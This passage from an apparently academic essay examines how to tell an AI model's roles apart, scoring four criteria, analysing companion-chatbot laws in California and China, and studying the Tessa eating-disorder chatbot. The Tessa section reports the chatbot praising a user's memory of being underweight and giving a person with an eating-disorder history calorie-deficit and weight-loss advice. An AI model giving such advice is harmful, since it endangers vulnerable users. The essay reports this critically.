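- *Self-presentation.* A university shows half its students the title "Course tutor" and the other half a cartoon owl called Otto. Nothing else differs.

So we can't work out any one feature from the other three. But what the model owes the student differs only in the first two pairs. Writing an email adds duties, such as not inventing an illness, and Robin's offer creates a lasting duty to whoever accepts it. The owl and the second university don't change what the model owes her. If the second university had forbidden its tutor to pass on what students write, its students would be better protected, but the relationship would differ as well as the setting. The relationship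 would also differ if Otto promised to keep secrets. Setting and self-presentation seem to matter mostly when they change the relationship.

### Verdicts and scores

The table gives the number of roles that each criterion finds in turns 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Consumer app | University | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function, by line of work | Three: educational help, emotional support, writing | The same three | The same three |
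| Relationship | Disputed | One: tutor | One: companion |
| Setting | One: assistant for any purpose | One: tutor | One: someone to talk to |
| Self-presentation | One: "AI assistant" | One: "Course tutor" | One: Robin |

Only the function criterion marks a change at turn 3, where the student says she feels hopeless. The next table gives each criterion's scores on the five tests for a usable and non-arbitrary boundary.

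| Test | Function | Relationship | Setting | Self-presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has the evidence | Good: a transcript records the work | Fair: promises leave a record, but we have to infer reliance | Good: rules and contracts exist in writing | Good: screenshots record it |
| Judges agree | Fair: trained coders agreed on about four replies in five | Fair: clear for the tutor, disputed in the consumer app | Good: judges read the same documents | Fair: titles are plain, manner is not |
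| Lines fall where duties differ | Fair: accuracy follows the task, secrecy often doesn't | Good: it compares what people owe each other | Fair: a post creates duties, but a broad post creates few | Fair: claims create duties, but most new names don't |
| Interested parties can't move the line | Fair: conduct is hard to disguise, but task lists are easy to rewrite | Good: renaming cancels no promise | Poor: the institution writes the description | Poor: a company can rename its product overnight |
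| There is a reason for the grain | Poor: the work doesn't show where to stop dividing it | Fair: duties give a stopping point, but exact matching splits almost everything | Fair: regulators divide by risk, while some companies don't divide at all | Poor: any change of manner could count |

The third row matters more than the others, because a criterion that ignores duties is no use for finding them. A simple total gives every row equal weight. With two points for "good" and one for "fair", relationship gets seven, setting six, function five and self-presentation four. But a rule that a model enters a new role every hour would also score six, because it ignores duties but gets full marks on the other three tests.

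### Tessa

The eating-disorders chatbot Tessa shows what each criterion can be used to detect in practice. The parties involved had different ideas about what Tessa was for, so its history is more complicated than Ting and colleagues' description of a supportive companion that acted as a weight-loss coach.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot built as a prevention course, with an introduction and eight scripted conversations for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. Topics included the thin ideal, healthy eating, exercise and bingeing. The researchers excluded anyone whose screening survey suggested she already had an eating disorder, and told her how to reach the helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the American charity that funded the project. But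 only 210 of the 2,409 users took that survey, and the others came through social media.

Even then, the scripted replies did not always suit what users said. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that the user could recognise a moment of confidence. The researchers read the transcripts and replaced most of the general praise with neutral replies.

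In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Cass's chief executive says NEDA's contract covered this change. NEDA's chief executive says that nobody told the charity and that it would not have approved the change.

In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline staff on a call that it would lay them off. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* quotes a recording in which the chair of the board said there would be "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline the year before. NEDA later said that its decisions about the helpline and the chatbot were separate, and that it had never meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection.

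In May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and should eat at most 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Tessa also suggested buying calipers to measure her body composition, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. Because Maxwell was trying the chatbot out, her screenshots show what it could tell people but not how many people it told.

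An auditor who applied the function criterion would have caught the weight-loss advice in the first transcript that contained it, if she had divided Tessa's work into narrow enough categories. In October 2022, NEDA had already received screenshots in which Tessa urged the head of another charity to choose fruit over an "unhealthy" bag of chips. Healthy eating was on the course's syllabus, so an auditor who classified this advice as "healthy eating" would have found Tessa doing its assigned job, while one who classified it as "dieting advice" would not.

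Applying the relationship criterion could have exposed the problem two months before the shutdown. The designers had directed people with eating disorders to the helpline instead of the chatbot. When NEDA closed the helpline and promoted Tessa, it sent them back to the chatbot. These users had fewer alternatives, and, as Maxwell pointed out, advice that might sound harmless to most people was dangerous for them. Tessa's obligations to its users had therefore grown, whether or not its replies had changed. But the criterion would not have revealed that Cass had changed the software.

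If roles are told apart by institutional setting, Tessa never changed roles. Its diet advice was against NEDA's policy, so it was breaking the rules of the role it already had. An auditor using this criterion would at least have read the contract, and might have learned from it that Cass and NEDA disagreed about what Tessa was allowed to do.

Self-presentation would have revealed the least. Even in its statement about the shutdown, NEDA still used the original course's name, describing Tessa as running the Body Positive program. An auditor who read NEDA's publicity closely might have asked why it was promoting a prevention course to people who were already ill.

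### How the law defines a companion

Legislators who want to regulate companion chatbots have to define them, and their definitions mix the criteria. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to keep up a relationship over several interactions.

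The statute excludes bots "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, technical assistance and a few similar purposes. It also excludes video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses.

China's rules on human-like AI interaction use different criteria. The draft, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), applied to public services that "simulate human personality traits, modes of thinking, and communication styles", and/or "engage in emotional interaction with humans". Five government agencies published the final measures on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

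| Criterion | California's SB 243 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Can meet social needs; exclusions by use | Engages in emotional interaction |
| Relationship | Can sustain one over several interactions | No requirement in the quoted test |
| Setting | Excludes some business uses | Covers services to the public in mainland China |
| Self-presentation | Human-like responses and features | Simulated personality and style |

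Whether a general-purpose model is covered depends on how a few small words are read. If "and/or" in the Chinese draft means "or", nearly every chat model is covered, since they all have a communication style. If it means "and", a model must also interact emotionally, though one consoling reply might be enough. In California's definition, "including by" could introduce requirements or only examples. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* joins the last two features with "and", while the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims joins them with "or".

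The model in the consumer app probably counts as a companion in California on either reading. It replies in a human-like way, can draw on the previous evening's conversation, and consoles the student when she is distressed. Calling it an assistant doesn't help the provider. Bass, Berry & Sims notes that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it is a companion. If we read the words literally, a bot that people use for comfort as well as work is not "used only for" work.

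SB 1119, a California law of September 2026, suggests that legislators do have general-purpose models in mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that they named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law keeps SB 243's definition and adds duties towards users under 18, most of which apply from July 2027.

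This law also uses institutional setting as a criterion. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) exempts colleges and universities that provide a companion chatbot "exclusively for use in educational settings". It is unclear whether a student's bedroom late at night counts as an educational setting. The exemption also covers only the new duties towards children, so if the university's tutor meets the definition in SB 243, the university still needs a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

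The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts California's definition of AI companions with the more technical one in New York's law, S-3008C, which refers to retaining a user's history and starting conversations unprompted. An auditor can check for these features, but they don't separate companions from assistants very well. Feng and colleagues found both features in both kinds of system, and had to sort the systems by their documented purpose. One system's documentation presented it as both. They also interviewed ten women who had built companions out of general-purpose models, which the providers' documentation would not have shown. Nine of the women described the result as a romantic partner.

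### A fixed order of priority

One way to combine the criteria is to rank them. A compliance officer might compare institutional positions first, because they are written down, and compare functions only when one of the two jobs has no institutional position.

This proposal breaks the rule that "same role" must be transitive. Suppose three people teach chemistry. Ines has a tutoring post at a university, Clara has one at a commercial exam school, and Boris helps a neighbour's daughter. Boris has no post, so we compare his work with Ines's and Clara's, and find that he shares a role with each of them. But Ines and Clara both have posts, so we compare those instead, and find that they don't share a role because their posts are at different institutions.

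We can repair the rule by labelling each job before comparing any two. Ines and Clara get the names of their posts, and Boris gets "teaches chemistry". This removes the contradiction, but Boris can't share a role with anyone who has a post, however similar their duties.

The bigger problem with ranking the criteria is that the first one decides nearly every case, because the others matter only when it gives no answer. If setting comes first, Tessa keeps its role even while it gives diet advice. If function comes first, Anna's doctor and her old friend have the same role when they look at her mole. Relationship is the best candidate for first place. Earp and colleagues note that relationships can extend beyond particular institutions, and an employee who meets her boss outside work still has to treat her as her boss. But in the consumer app, where judges disagree about the relationship, the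 next criterion has to decide. If that is function, the model changes roles just because it wrote a few sympathetic sentences.

The model keeps its role at turn 3 in all three versions of the conversation if setting comes first, and changes role in all three if function does. The compliance officer has therefore decided the case by choosing the order of the criteria, before reading what the student wrote.

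### A cluster of features

A cluster rule counts two jobs as the same role if they share enough features, for example at least three of the four. No single feature is necessary, just as a game can lack a ball, a winner or a second player and still be a game.

A company could start with a university's course tutor and change one feature in each new version. First it changes the work from teaching chemistry to emotional support. Then the model starts promising confidential nightly talks, which changes the relationship. Next the company moves the service from the university to a companion app, and finally it renames the tutor Robin. Each version shares three of the four features with the one before, so the company can claim every time that the role is the same, even though the last version shares none of them with the first.

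Comparing every job with fixed examples avoids this. We could call a job tutoring if it shares at least three of its four features with a typical tutor, and companionship if it shares at least three with a typical companion. A job that qualified as both would need at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 features that typical tutors and companions have in common. So no job can be both if typical tutors and companions have at most one feature in common.

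At turn 3, the university's model is doing a supporter's work, but it is still a tutor because it has a tutor's relationship, post and title. Robin has all four features of a companion, and turn 3 is the most typical thing it does all evening. Some jobs will fit neither type. The model in the consumer app does a supporter's work, but its title is "AI assistant", its post fits anything, and judges disagree about its relationship. It doesn't have three features of either type, so the rule gives no answer. We could add "assistant" as a third type, but that description would fit whatever the model does.

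Voting also lets unimportant features outweigh important ones. Suppose the university allows its tutor to promise one student that it will never pass on what she writes. The promise changes the tutor's relationship with her, but its work, post and title stay the same. By three votes to one, it has the same role as a tutor that may pass on what students write, even though the difference matters a great deal to her. We could give the relationship more weight, but for a change in the relationship alone to split a role, the other three features together must fall short of the threshold. The same relationship would then be necessary for the same role, and the rule would no longer be a cluster rule.

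### Starting from what the model owes

A duty-first rule counts A and B as the same role if and only if whoever fills them has the same duties and permissions towards the person served. It can't produce the contradictions of the other two rules, because "has exactly the same duties as" is transitive. It also settles how finely to divide roles, since we stop when a further division would make no difference to anyone's duties. Under this rule, Otto the owl and the course tutor have the same role, and so do the tutors at the two universities.

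The duty-first rule is close to the relationship criterion, which also compares what people owe each other, but it doesn't require us to decide what kind of relationship the student and the model have. We can ask directly whether the model may repeat what she wrote, and accept any relevant evidence, including a promise, a university regulation or the nature of the task.

Taken literally, the rule would give a tutor a new role whenever she promised to return an essay by Friday. It must therefore exclude duties that end with the task, as the rule for transitions between roles already does, and duties that everyone has, such as responding decently to someone in distress.

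The more serious objection is that the duty-first rule is circular. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted to use a system's role to find out what it should do. Under this rule, we have to know what the model owes the student before we can identify its role, so we can't use the role to work out what it owes her. We could safely use a few undisputed duties to check whether a criterion separates roles correctly, but a definition also has to work in disputed cases, where we don't know the duties.

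A defender can reply that duties depend on facts about reliance, vulnerability and authority, which we can find before we name a role. We can test this by imagining an observer who can read everything the student and the model have written, as well as the company's advertising, but has never heard of tutors or counsellors.

The observer could find out a lot about reliance. In Tessa's case, she could see that tens of thousands of people used a helpline, and that NEDA closed it and pointed people to a chatbot. But reliance doesn't always create a duty. If the model has written two of a student's assessed lab reports, the student may be relying on it for the third, yet it doesn't owe her one. The observer can explain why without the idea of a tutor, because helping someone cheat is unfair to the other students whoever does it.

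Expectations that rely on established roles are harder for the observer to understand. Anna expects her doctor to keep secrets because he is a doctor, and the observer can't understand that expectation without learning what doctors are. AI models have fewer settled conventions, so what a user may expect depends more on what the company and the model have led the user to expect.

Vulnerability is easier to find, since the observer can see that the student hasn't slept or that someone has a history of eating disorders. But the observer can't tell from vulnerability who has to help, because a sleepless student is vulnerable to everyone she writes to that night. Vulnerability mostly makes existing duties stronger. SB 1119 treats age this way. It would require Robin's company to take reasonable measures against encouraging a 17-year-old to rely on Robin for emotional support, but it adds no such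 duty for an adult.

"Authority" can mean power or the right to use it. The observer can see power when someone marks exams, reports students to the university, or gives advice that students follow as if it were an order. The right to do these things usually comes with a role, so only power can come before the role. Power alone may be enough to create many duties. For example, an impostor who marks exams has no right to do so, but he still owes the students fair marks.

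Earp and colleagues' example of the lonely user whose chatbot won't discuss his feelings supports the defender. If we drop the labels "mental health screener" and "maths tutor", and say only that one service invited him to describe his mood while the other has taught him quadratic equations, the refusal still seems worse from the first service.

However, these facts don't determine the exact terms of every duty. Two countries may have different rules about whether a counsellor can speak to the parents of a 17-year-old client, even though clients in both are equally dependent on their counsellors. The observer could work out from this dependence that a counsellor should be careful with what the client says, but she would have to look up the rule about parents, even though clients rely on it once it is public.

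So the reply answers the circularity objection for some duties, and conventions have to supply the rest. It also reduces a word like "counsellor" to a convenient name for duties that usually come together, so that a client who hears it knows to expect all of them. Hardimon, who thought the role itself gives a requirement its force, would say this leaves out the most important thing about roles. But a student doesn't need to settle that question to find out whether the model may repeat what she told it.

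At turn 3, the university's model owes the student a humane reply, and it should tell her who else could help. A tutor already has these duties, so the model's role stays the same. In the companion app, the company invited her to confide in Robin, so Robin also owes her some attention to how she is the next day. But it took on that duty before she mentioned her sleepless night, so its role doesn't change either.

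In the consumer app, judges could disagree about whether the model is her tutor, her confidant or neither, and still agree that it owes her a humane reply and has not yet taken on any lasting duty. The duty-first rule therefore gives an answer at turn 3, where the relationship criterion did not. But the next evening, when she writes that the model is the only one she talks to, the same judges may disagree about how far the company led her to rely on it.
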